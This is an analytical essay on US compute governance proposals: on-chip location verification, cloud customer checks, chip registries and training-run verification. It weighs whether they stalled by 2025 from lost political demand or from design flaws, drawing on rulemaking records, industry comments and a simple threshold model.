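# Why compute governance proposals stalled: lost political demand or flaws in their design

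## What was proposed, and in what sense did it stall?

Compute governance means steering artificial intelligence (AI) development by controlling, tracking or checking the chips it needs. Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI systems. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training a leading model takes so many that people write the total as a power of ten.

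Governments already use control over chips as a policy tool. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, began requiring a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China. Each licence covers a particular item and recipient, and BIS generally presumed it would refuse applications for these chips.

Between 2021 and 2024, researchers and US officials proposed going much further, with chips that could prove their location or limit what they did, identity checks on people who rent computing power, and official records of who holds which chips. By the end of 2025, none of these was a general legal requirement. One explanation is that workable ideas lost political support when US policy turned to competitiveness and exports in 2025. Another is that the ideas already had drawbacks and technical gaps, which the turn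 in policy only exposed. To tell which is right, we need to know what people proposed, for what purpose, and how far each proposal got.

### Why chips looked like a good point of control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), by 19 researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, is the classic statement of the case for governing AI through compute. The technical inputs to an AI system are data, algorithms and compute. Once somebody publishes a dataset or an algorithm, anyone can copy it for almost nothing. Algorithms are also hard to hold back, as the US government learned in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects, and the paper's argument rests on four properties that follow from this or from the way the industry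 makes them.

Large-scale AI work is detectable because it takes thousands of specialised chips in one place, drawing a great deal of power. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres in the world had a power capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. They give a Microsoft site in Iowa, which is in that size class, as an example of where GPT-4-scale training happens. Most big data centres hold ordinary servers, though, so you can't tell what goes on inside a large building with cooling towers from a satellite image alone.

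Chips are also excludable, because anyone who wants to run a computation must own chips or rent time on them, and the owner can always disconnect a user. Two people cannot use the same processing capacity at once, whereas any number can use the same algorithm.

Compute can also be measured. Officials can count chips and look up their rated speed, and speed multiplied by time gives the number of operations (FLOP). President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used this arithmetic to set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 operations and for computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that limit, running at full speed, would take 10^6 seconds, or a little under 12 days, to reach the training threshold. As of February 2024, no publicly known model had crossed that threshold.

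The last property is that very few firms supply advanced chips and computing power. One Dutch company, ASML, builds all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan held roughly 90 percent of the contract market for advanced manufacturing in 2020, Samsung held the rest, and Nvidia designed over 90 percent of the graphics processors in data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the rental of computing power outside China. A requirement that binds a few companies in a few countries therefore covers nearly all advanced chips.

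Regulating only the harmful uses of AI, as governments do with most products, would be hard because a finished model is a file that people can steal or post online. Running one copy also takes far less hardware than training did, so regulators would struggle to find every copy. Sastry and colleagues concluded that governments would have to watch development too, and that compute was the input they could most feasibly watch.

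The same paper also acknowledged the limits of compute governance. Compute is a rough proxy for danger, because some narrow systems, in biology for example, could do harm with little of it, and better algorithms keep lowering the amount needed for a given capability. A regulator's records of every large training run would be valuable to spies. Some of the proposed mechanisms were already in pilots while others still needed basic research, and the paper's 19 authors disagreed about which, if any, were desirable. The paper presented compute governance as a set of options with warnings, not as a single programme that could succeed or fail as a whole.

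### The four families of proposal

*Hardware mechanisms* are functions in a chip, its firmware or its server that report on the chip or restrict its use. The best-known early plan is *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It started from the premise that export controls are blunt: they act at the moment of sale, smugglers get round them, and broad bans lose American firms business. CNAS proposed putting a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip that would stop the chip working without valid firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop this. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in their *Interim Report* on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", had international agreements in mind from the start.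 The simplest hardware mechanism is location verification, which checks that a chip is in the country or at the site where its licence allows it to be. *Tracking AI Chips*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats it as a key proposal for catching smuggled chips.

*Cloud customer verification* would require cloud companies to verify who rents their computing power. Banks have long had a similar duty, called "know your customer" or KYC. Officials acted on this idea before AI researchers did. In January 2021, on the last full day of his first term, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign cloud customers because hackers were renting American servers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) applied the idea to AI. A Chinese company that could not buy a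 controlled chip could still rent one over the internet, and American providers did not have to check who was renting. The paper proposed applying the duty only above a threshold of total operations, which providers could calculate from the chip-hours they billed.

A *chip registry* is an official record of who holds which AI chips and where. In the version that Sastry and colleagues outlined, manufacturers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer to a ledger, and auditors would check for missing chips. This is meant to address diversion, in which an exported chip goes to a place or user its licence does not allow. Governments could also use the registry to see how much computing power each actor had. Every chip would need a physical identifier that nobody could easily remove, and how to add one cheaply without damaging the chip was an open question in 2024.

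*Training-run verification*, the most far-reaching proposal, means checking from outside what AI training a set of chips has carried out. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out the original design, in which chips occasionally record their work and inspectors compare a sample of those records with the developer's account. Shavit proposed it because training a useful model and training a dangerous one look the same from outside the building, so a worried government may end up blocking both. Shavit took nuclear inspections as the precedent and presented the scheme as a list of problems for others to solve, well short of something a government could adopt.

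These families of proposals depend on one another. Shavit's inspectors need trustworthy firmware on the chips and something like a registry to confirm that no hidden stock of chips exists. CNAS also assumed that someone would track chip ownership and carry out inspections. A gap in one proposal can therefore stall another that looks sound on its own.

### One set of tools, two purposes

Some people wanted these tools for export control, to keep advanced chips and the computing power they supply from China, especially its military. Others wanted them for oversight, so that governments could see, and if necessary stop, dangerous AI development anywhere, including in California.

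Many of the proposals were meant to serve both export controls and oversight of AI development. CNAS described enforcing export controls as the promising near-term use of the chips it proposed, and policing AI agreements as a later one. Egan and Heim argued that customer checks would close a gap in the China controls and give Washington an early view of who was building the most powerful models. Training-run verification is almost entirely a tool for oversight. Shavit distinguishes a government checking companies within its borders from states checking one another, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) applies hardware guarantees to international security problems.

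The purposes differ in whom they burden and what they assume about China. An export-control tool falls mainly on foreign buyers and the firms that sell to them, while a tool for overseeing domestic developers falls on American AI companies, which have lobbyists in Washington. Export control treats China as an adversary to shut out, but a treaty needs its consent and cooperation with inspectors. Shavit suggested that reliable verification might let the United States relax its chip restrictions, since China could then show it was using the chips for agreed purposes.

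Treaties also require more difficult engineering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms by technical readiness and found that those most necessary for verifying a treaty, such as on-chip meters that count operations, were the least mature. The ratings come from a review of published work, not new hardware tests, but they suggest that whether the technology is ready depends on what it is for. Political support also depends on the purpose, since a government can lose interest in supervising its own AI companies and remain just as determined to keep chips from China.

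BIS itself mixed the two. In October 2023, in a rule about exports to China, it asked the public for ways to stop controlled chips from being used to train large AI models with worrying capabilities, a concern that oversight advocates share. It suggested one design in which a group of up to 256 AI chips could communicate freely with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group, so that a buyer could train small and medium-sized models but nothing larger. Chips with this limit might then be exempt from the export licence requirement.

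### How a US rule comes into force

Congress passes laws, and agencies such as BIS write detailed rules under powers that laws give them. A president can order an agency to start on a rule, but the order seldom binds companies directly. The agency may first ask for views, in a request for comment or an "advance notice". It then publishes a proposed rule, companies and the public send in comments, and the agency considers them before issuing a final rule. Until that last step nobody has to do anything. When Commerce proposed its cloud rule, the law firm Steptoe told clients, in *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers*, that the proposal placed no immediate obligations on industry. ("IaaS", infrastructure as a service, is the trade's term for renting out computing power.)

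The cloud rule took three years to go from presidential order to proposed rule, across two administrations of different parties. According to BIS's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), the order dates from January 2021, the advance notice from that September and the proposed rule from 29 January 2024, with comments due by 29 April.

Agencies can move much faster when they choose to, by issuing an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has finished collecting comments. For example, BIS set its October 2023 chip controls to take effect on 16 November and kept the comment period open until 17 January 2024 (BIS, 2023).

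A bill becomes law only if both chambers of Congress pass it and the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto. Most bills never get that far, so sponsors often try to attach theirs to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, which Congress reliably passes.

### How far each proposal had got by the end of 2025

Adoption has five stages: an idea in the research literature, an official request for comment, a proposed rule or bill, a binding requirement, and working enforcement. A binding requirement does not guarantee working enforcement. The chip export controls have bound exporters since 2022, yet CNAS was already describing ongoing smuggling in January 2024. Here, a proposal has "stalled" if it stopped before becoming a binding requirement.

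| Proposal | Furthest official step by the end of 2025 | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Chip Security Act, before Congress from May 2025 | Bill |
| On-chip limits on use | Questions in the BIS chip rule of October 2023 | Request for comment |
| Cloud customer verification | BIS proposal of January 2024 | Proposed rule |
| Chip registry | Chip Security Act of May 2025, which would let the Commerce Department keep a record of exported chips | Bill |
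| Training-run verification | None; a proposed rule of September 2024 covered only self-reporting by developers | Idea |

"Stalled" fits the cloud rule best. BIS proposed it in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), and it would have required American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Comments closed in April 2024, and twenty months later there was still no final rule. In a May 2025 policy statement, BIS did warn that Americans may need a licence to support AI training if they know it is for a company headquartered in China. But that duty depends on what a provider knows, and no rule required providers to check every customer's identity. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*, a legal commentary, concluded that no US export control would restrict the provision of cloud computing at all once BIS formally withdrew the AI Diffusion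 Rule, a January 2025 regulation on worldwide chip exports.

Location verification was a more recent official proposal. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 and said at the time that the necessary technology existed, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill had not passed by December 2025, but seven months without passage is ordinary, so it was better described as pending than stalled. On-chip limits had gone no further than the questions BIS asked in 2023.

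The Chip Security Act also contained the core of a chip registry. As introduced, it would authorise the Secretary of Commerce to record the location and current end-user of each exported chip. For training-run verification, "stalled" means that no US agency or bill had taken up the core idea. The closest an agency came to either a registry or verification was a rule BIS proposed in September 2024 to collect regular reports from developers of the largest models and owners of large computing clusters. The rule would have produced a list of clusters rather than a ledger of individual chips and their transfers, and companies would have reported on their own training rather than being checked from outside. The proposal also rested on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The EU's AI Act does set a binding compute threshold, with extra duties for developers of models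 trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. But as Ansari points out, this threshold depends on developers' own figures, and the EU, the United States and Britain had not built any independent technical means of checking them.

Some of these proposals advanced again in late 2026. Congressional negotiators considered adding the Chip Security Act to the NDAA, after a House committee had passed a version in March (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). In November, the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule to close a loophole in its AI chip controls (Dille 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*).

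## What does each explanation claim, and what does it predict?

The moves of late 2026 fit either explanation. The proposals might have come back because politicians wanted them again, or because the people drafting them had dropped the parts that didn't work. The record can only count as evidence if each explanation makes predictions that could turn out to be false.

### Lost demand

Chip tracking is useful only to a government that wants to keep chips out of certain hands, so it can lose its value even if nothing is wrong with the tool. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made this argument in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer. He said location verification "only makes sense as a policy lever" while Washington cares about restricting China's access to chips, and that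 this might not last much longer. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, told Transformer that White House policy had shifted towards protecting US chip firms' market share. The administration had already relaxed export controls on some Nvidia chips. If Chinese firms can buy a chip legally, they have less reason to smuggle it, so there is less smuggling for a tracker to detect.

Advocates of the Chip Security Act put more of the blame on industry. *The Chip Security Act*, from CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, describes a "Catch-22" in which trade groups say location checks need validation at global scale before Congress requires them, but oppose the law that would bring about global use. It notes that Nvidia itself has called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop" and that working prototypes exist on Nvidia's H100 chips. It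 also suggests a motive, since a chip company profits from each sale wherever the chip ends up, and cites David Sacks, the White House AI czar, who said companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable".

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who once worked as a particle physicist and designed chips, told Reuters that the tracking technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. In November 2026, Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could implement the act's measures, according to Newsroom America, but he had nothing in writing.

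Industry opposition alone can't explain a change in 2025, because chip companies had the same reasons to dislike tracking in 2023. According to the lost-demand explanation, politicians became less willing to overrule the companies.

Anyone who attributes the stall to lost demand also has to specify whose demand fell. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Intelligence Committee, introduced the Chip Security Act four months into the new administration, and the House version had sponsors from both parties. In July 2025 the White House recommended in its AI Action Plan that the government explore location verification. Keeping chips from China plainly still had support in Congress and, to some extent, in the White House, even as the White House eased some of the controls.

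The Catch-22 argument is also weaker than it looks. Nobody can prove that a system works worldwide without using it worldwide, but companies and officials could run a trial on a few thousand chips without any new law. Nvidia's statement about feasibility settles only part of the question, because smugglers may still be able to fool a system that can be built.

### Design flaws

The chip industry makes the bluntest case for this explanation. In the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), its president, John Neuffer, rejected blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that rushing them into law could undermine trust in American chips abroad. In July 2025, the association, TechNet and other trade groups had already asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee for a full review of technical feasibility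 before any legislation, Transformer reported. Their letter said the act might cost too much and still miss its goals.

These groups represent companies that would have to pay for the checks, but critics who don't sell chips also object. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, sets out the security-policy case against the bill. Critics expect that China could fake the location signals. They also think the act's six-month deadline is unrealistic because major chip changes take two to three years, and they note that the network of trusted servers the checks rely on does not exist yet. Even if the engineering were perfect, they object, a chip's location would not show who is using it. A chip in Singapore, exactly where its licence allows, might be working for an American university or a Chinese military contractor.

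CSIS concluded that hardware mandates cannot replace investigators and intelligence. It recommended an independent feasibility review, voluntary verification and more resources for BIS, and said cloud companies should verify their customers. Because CSIS rejected one kind of compute governance but endorsed another, its technical objections are unlikely to be cover for a dislike of regulation.

Some of the most useful evidence comes from researchers who want these tools to succeed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes placing a secure processor beside each AI chip to enforce agreed rules, and calls this "technically quite ambitious". Keeping the checks up to date as AI changes could be slow and expensive, and some people would always have access to chips outside the scheme. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists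 open problems, including cost and lead time. The hardware would also need to resist physical attack, perhaps by states, without exposing its owners' secrets, and to work across many chip and network designs.

Those admissions concern the most ambitious proposals, though, and don't show that an identity check at a cloud company would fail. Ansari rates cloud customer checks, software-based location checks and chip registries as "near-term", which means they need engineering work but no fundamental research. On-chip meters and cryptographic proof of training still need research and have no working prototypes.

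The best version of the design-flaw explanation holds that gaps in the proposals had no consequences while the proposals were only papers and requests for comment, but became a reason to stop once US policymakers began to weigh lost chip sales heavily. It doesn't claim that every proposal was bad.

### A threshold model

A simple model shows how the two explanations fit together. Suppose a government adopts a proposal when

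V > C + p × L

Here V is the proposal's political value to the people who decide, and C is the cost of carrying it out, including any sales that companies lose. The last term is the expected damage from failure, where p is the probability that the tool fails and L is the damage a failure would cause, for example because officials relied on a check that smugglers had learned to fool. The lost-demand explanation is that V fell, while the design-flaw explanation is that the right-hand side was high all along.

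In an invented example, V falls from 10 to 4, and the drawbacks of four proposals (everything on the right-hand side) total 2, 3, 6 and 9. At the start, the government would adopt all four. After the fall, it would adopt only the first two. The other two did not get any worse, so the fall in V explains why they stopped when they did. But V fell equally for all four, so only the difference in drawbacks explains why those two stopped and the first two didn't.

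Now suppose V recovers to 7. The proposal costing 6 returns, but the one costing 9 does not. Someone who studied only the first would correctly conclude that politics had been the obstacle, and someone who studied only the second would correctly conclude that it needed a better design. Lost demand could not explain the failure of a proposal costing 12, because it would not have passed even at the start.

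The model also shows why people argue so much about testing. Suppose the proposal with a total cost of 6 has a direct cost of 2 and a one-in-five chance of a failure that would cause damage of 20: 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 6. If a successful trial cuts the chance of failure to one in twenty, the total falls to 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 3, and the government would adopt the proposal even if V is 4. A trial can therefore lead a government to adopt a proposal without any change in politics, and an opponent who prevents trials can keep a sound proposal looking too risky to adopt.

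The direct cost of location verification is small. CSIS gives estimates of under $1 million for the firmware update and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, whereas designing a leading AI chip costs $500 million or more. Staff and audits would add to the cost, but the main disagreement is over how likely the checks are to fail and how many foreign buyers they would deter.

### Solutions that wait for an opening

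In the model, a government adopts a proposal as soon as the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, but in practice somebody must have a proposal ready by then. The political scientist John Kingdon described how this happens in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of health and transport policy in the US federal government.

Kingdon argued that problems, solutions and politics develop largely independently. Specialists work on solutions for years, often before anyone in power is interested. Then a crisis or a change of administration opens what Kingdon called a policy window, and people who have been promoting a solution attach it to whatever problem politicians now want to solve. The window may soon close. Cloud customer checks fit this pattern well, because officials first proposed them to counter hackers and researchers later applied the idea to AI.

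Kingdon's account leaves room for both explanations. Good ideas may have to wait for political demand, but he also held that they must first survive scrutiny among specialists, and that technical feasibility and tolerable cost help decide which ones do. A proposal with unsolved engineering problems may not be ready when demand returns. Those periods are therefore especially informative, because they show which proposals lacked only political support.

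### Five tests

The two explanations lead to different expectations on five points.

| Test | If demand was lost | If the designs were flawed |
|---|---|---|
| When the proposal stopped | After January 2025, having advanced until then | Often earlier, while officials still wanted it |
| Which proposals kept support | Those that served the new priorities, even if costly | The cheapest and most mature, whatever their purpose |
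| How fast they return once demand does | Within months, using existing drafts | Only after more engineering or trials |
| What form they return in | Much as first proposed | Without their costliest or least proven parts |
| What opponents do once pressed | Stop calling the tool infeasible and supply it | Keep objecting, with evidence of failures |

*Timing* can provide stronger evidence against the lost-demand explanation than for it. If a proposal had already stalled in 2024, a policy change in 2025 can't have been the cause. If it stalled in 2025, either explanation could be right, because a costly proposal might survive until politicians start to weigh its costs. It's also hard to tell when a proposal stalled, because a few months without activity are weak evidence in a process as slow as the cloud rule's.

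To learn anything from which proposals kept support, we need to compare proposals of similar readiness. Location checks are both relatively mature and useful for export control, so both explanations predict that they would do well. But Ansari rates cloud customer checks and chip registries as equally ready. If location checks kept more support than those two, technical maturity would not explain the difference, though other drawbacks might. For example, Ansari regards the main objection to switching chips off remotely as political, because many countries would refuse to give a foreign government that power.

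*Speed of return* has to include more than how quickly a bill passes, because Congress can pass one in weeks if it wants to, even if the bill requires technology nobody has finished. A quick vote would show that demand had returned and a draft was ready, but we would know the design was sound only if chips passed the required checks in ordinary data centres.

How to interpret the *form of return* depends on who wanted the missing parts removed. If a bill lost a provision because engineers doubted it would work, that supports the design-flaw explanation. But if it lost a workable provision because chip companies disliked it, political demand had returned but was too weak to overcome the companies' opposition.

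Advocates claim that industry's doubts were a pretext, and the best check on that claim is what opponents do once pressed. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Nvidia was requiring "neoclouds" outside the United States, cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use Nvidia's own software to prove where their chips were. The news came before Nvidia's Jensen Huang was due to face Congress. Conduct like this counts against the view that tracking is infeasible, but it doesn't refute it, because a company may offer a mild voluntary check to head off a strict compulsory one, and software that works for honest customers may not catch smugglers.

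### What could mislead the tests

The costs of these proposals fall on a few well-organised companies. Isaacs (2025), a vice president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, told the Senate Finance Committee that the association represented 99 percent of the US chip industry by revenue. The benefits of catching smugglers are spread across the country, and few voters will write to a senator about them. A legislator who hears mainly from the companies that would pay can therefore see a proposal as expensive even if it would cost the country little.

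The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) also objected on procedural grounds, complaining that senators had put another chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, into their version of the defence bill without the normal committee review. Lobbying can block both sound and flawed proposals, so we can infer little about a measure's quality from industry opposition to it.

BIS is also a small agency for its workload. Transformer called its resources "extremely constrained", and CSIS judged that it lacked the staff and tools to follow chips through global supply chains. It might leave a rule unfinished because it had too few people to write it, even if the rule was sound and officials wanted it. But Congress sets the agency's budget, so persistent underfunding may be a sign of weak political demand. The shortage is a reason both for and against location checks, because automatic alerts would spare inspectors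 some travel but somebody would still have to investigate each alert.

Lastly, people often judge a tool by a purpose it wasn't built for. The objection about the chip in Singapore is fair if the aim is to control what people do with AI, but it matters much less if the aim is to find chips that have left Singapore. CSET assessed location verification for that narrower aim. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges that its scheme would cover only the most compute-intensive AI. This limit would be a serious flaw in a plan to stop terrorists from misusing small models, but a minor one in a treaty between governments that train the largest models.

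Advocates change the purpose as well. The CAIS Action Fund, whose parent organisation works on the dangers of advanced AI, defended the Chip Security Act almost entirely by arguing that it would stop smuggling and let American firms export more to trusted countries. In the threshold model, the same chip function has a different V for each purpose.

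## Did the proposals stop moving before or after the 2025 change in US policy?

Two of the best-known proposals were no longer advancing when President Trump took office on 20 January 2025, which suggests that the 2025 policy shift did not stop them. By then, BIS had taken no public step on its question about on-chip limits for a year, or on the cloud rule for almost nine months.

| Proposal | Last official step before 20 January 2025 | Time since that step | What followed in 2025 |
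|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip limits on use | Comments on the BIS question closed, 17 January 2024 | 12 months | Nothing |
| Cloud customer verification | Comments on the proposed rule closed, 29 April 2024 | Almost 9 months | Nothing |
| Customer checks at computing clusters in California | Governor vetoed SB 1047, 29 September 2024 | Almost 4 months | A new state law without the checks, September |
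| Regular reports on large training runs and clusters | Comments on the proposed rule closed, 11 October 2024 | Just over 3 months | Trump revoked the order behind it, 20 January |
| Worldwide chip licensing (AI Diffusion Rule) | BIS published a binding rule, 15 January 2025 | 5 days | BIS announced it would rescind the rule, 13 May |
| Location verification and a chip registry | None | – | Chip Security Act, May; White House support for exploring location checks, July |

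### The on-chip question and the cloud rule

Proposals for on-chip limits stopped moving first. In October 2023 BIS asked for designs that would be hard to get around, with estimates of how long they would take, what they would cost and whether anyone would buy the chips. These questions imply that BIS didn't have a design yet. In December it gave companies another month to answer.

BIS had asked about slowing the connection between a group of AI chips and everything outside the group. On the last day, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) answered in one paragraph of a 21-page submission and offered no design. It doubted that anyone could track the more than one trillion semiconductors that the industry ships each year, but most of these are simple parts for products such as cars and washing machines, and BIS hadn't asked about tracking them. It also warned that foreign buyers would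 avoid chips they suspected Washington of using to watch them. This concern was more relevant, and the industry raised it a year before the change of administration.

BIS published no proposal in the following twelve months, although it was still determined to keep chips from China. In December 2024 it added 140 entities to its trade blacklist and restricted exports of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. On-chip limits made no progress even while demand for export controls was strong, as we would expect if flaws in their design were holding them back.

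The cloud rule is harder to interpret because it was late from the start. Trump's order of January 2021 gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose identity checks. According to Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows federal rulemaking, the department didn't send a proposed rule to White House reviewers until August 2023, and the review took another five months. Even so, Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024), a law firm's note to clients, predicted a final rule within months.

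Nine months is not unusually long for a rule of this kind. The Commerce Department took about 14 months, from November 2019 to January 2021, to turn a proposal for blocking risky foreign technology deals into a rule. But the office handling the cloud rule could work much faster. After proposing the cloud rule, it started work on a ban on Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars. It proposed the ban in September 2024 and had a final rule by mid-January 2025, while the cloud rule was still unfinished.

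The office may have cared more about cars, or it may have found the cloud rule harder to write. The comments it received support the second possibility, at least for part of the rule. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from a technology policy think tank, agreed with the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American servers but found "multiple deficiencies" in the means. CSET's *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* recommended proceeding only with the identity checks for now. The rule would also have made cloud companies report foreign customers who trained certain large AI models, and BIS still had to work out which models counted. BIS could have separated the identity checks, which were further along, from the reports, but it didn't. Nobody outside the government knows whether officials considered doing so.

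The delay is only weak evidence that the rule was flawed. Suppose that a sound rule with full political support has a 60 percent chance of being unfinished nine months after comments close, and that a flawed rule has a 90 percent chance. Starting from even odds, the probability of a flaw would then be 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60 percent. These percentages are invented, but any plausible ones give a similar result because sound rules are often late too. The silence on on-chip limits is stronger evidence of a flaw because it lasted longer and BIS never produced a draft.

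### California's veto

SB 1047, a California bill, would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. It also contained a state version of cloud customer verification. Anyone operating a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second would have had to identify customers who rented enough of it to train a model covered by the bill, ask about their business purpose, keep records for seven years and be able to shut their work down.

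The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) mentioned the companies that supply computing power only once, when describing the bill, and did not object to the customer checks. He objected to using cost and computation to decide which models to regulate, arguing that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law aimed only at the biggest could give the public "a false sense of security". Sastry and colleagues had acknowledged the same weakness in February 2024, calling compute a rough proxy for danger.

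Newsom also opened by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and warned against curtailing innovation. Concern about competitiveness was therefore already influencing AI policy in 2024, under a Democratic governor.

A year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, even though Newsom had criticised the earlier bill's compute threshold. But it omits the customer checks for computing clusters, which his veto message had not mentioned. A flaw in the checks does not easily explain their omission. It seems more likely that legislators were writing a narrower bill that asked less of fewer companies, and had little reason to reopen a fight with cloud providers over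 one provision.

### A reporting rule with little time to stall

The best support for the lost-demand explanation is the proposed rule that would have required regular reports on large training runs and computing clusters. In January 2024, BIS sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning the most powerful models. In September it proposed replacing this one-off survey with quarterly notifications. A company planning a training run of more than 10^26 operations in the next six months would have to tell BIS. It would then have 30 days to answer BIS's questions about its security measures, who held the finished model and how the model had performed in safety tests. Owners of large clusters would also have to report.

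BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, and that reporting would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's main business lobby, said BIS hadn't justified quarterly reporting and asked for annual reports. The Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wanted BIS to go further and keep a registry of large collections of chips in the United States. It suggested that BIS could eventually check the registry against chips that verified their own location and use.

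The BIS proposal required no new technology, and BIS had already collected the information once. Comments closed on 11 October 2024, and 101 days later Trump revoked the executive order that had required BIS to write the rule. That was too little time to tell whether the proposal had already stalled.

Such a rule was still legally possible after the revocation, because BIS had also relied on the Defense Production Act, which remained in force. That law lets the president demand information from companies about their capacity to support national defence. Officials who wanted the reports could have drafted a new order. This is good evidence that demand for oversight fell, but we can infer less from it about the more ambitious proposals, since self-reporting avoids the technical problem of checking a training run from outside.

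Only the cloud rule's section on AI training came from the revoked order. The identity checks came from an order that Trump had signed in January 2021 and later left in place, so his new administration could have finished that part of the rule.

### Two changes of policy in 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on the first day of his new term, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), a notice to Congress. Three days later, the White House issued a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which directed agencies to identify actions taken under the old order that might conflict with American dominance in AI, and to suspend, revise or rescind them. The change extended beyond safety policy. The American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA) warned members that it might affect visa policies for skilled workers, which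 Biden's order had also covered.

On 11 February, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. But he also promised to protect American chip technology from theft and misuse and to stop adversaries acquiring AI capabilities. The administration had by then turned against oversight of American developers but still supported export control.

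The AI Diffusion Rule showed how differently the two administrations thought about exports. BIS published it in the last week of Biden's presidency to regulate the worldwide spread of advanced chips and the most powerful models. Under the rule, the United States and 18 close allies could buy chips with few restrictions, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained largely shut out. Most other countries could import no more than the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027, with larger allowances for companies or governments that met security conditions. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's survey *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026), BIS also meant to restrict China's use of computing power in data centres abroad.

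Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI diffusion rule. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officers to ignore it in the meantime, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reported. BIS said that the rule would have stifled American innovation and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status, and it promised a replacement. An article in National Law Review pointed out that BIS was discarding a flawed rule before it had another ready. No replacement appeared in 2025, and BIS withdrew a later draft from White House review in March 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

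Judging by timing, this is a clear case of lost demand, since BIS had made the rule binding before new officials abandoned it. But the officials' complaints about its design were not new, as companies had made many of them in January. The new officials gave more weight to lost sales and annoyed allies, which broadly fits the threshold model.

The day after publishing the Diffusion Rule, BIS issued another rule requiring chip factories and packaging companies to do more to check who their customers were, including through a "know your customer" form. BIS didn't rescind this rule in May. The new administration was evidently willing to keep some customer checks when they were meant to stop Chinese firms from having advanced chips made abroad.

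Support for the China controls themselves weakened later in 2025, after an initial tightening. Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to fall within BIS's 2023 limits so that it could sell the chip in China. In April the Trump administration required a licence for the H20. It reversed course in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. On 8 December, Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power by BIS's measure, in return for 25 percent of the revenue.

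One day earlier, congressional leaders had published the final text of the annual defence bill without the GAIN AI Act, which the Senate had included in October. The act would have required chip companies to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Nvidia lobbied hard against the act, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, visited Washington in the days before the act was removed. The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, also opposed it.

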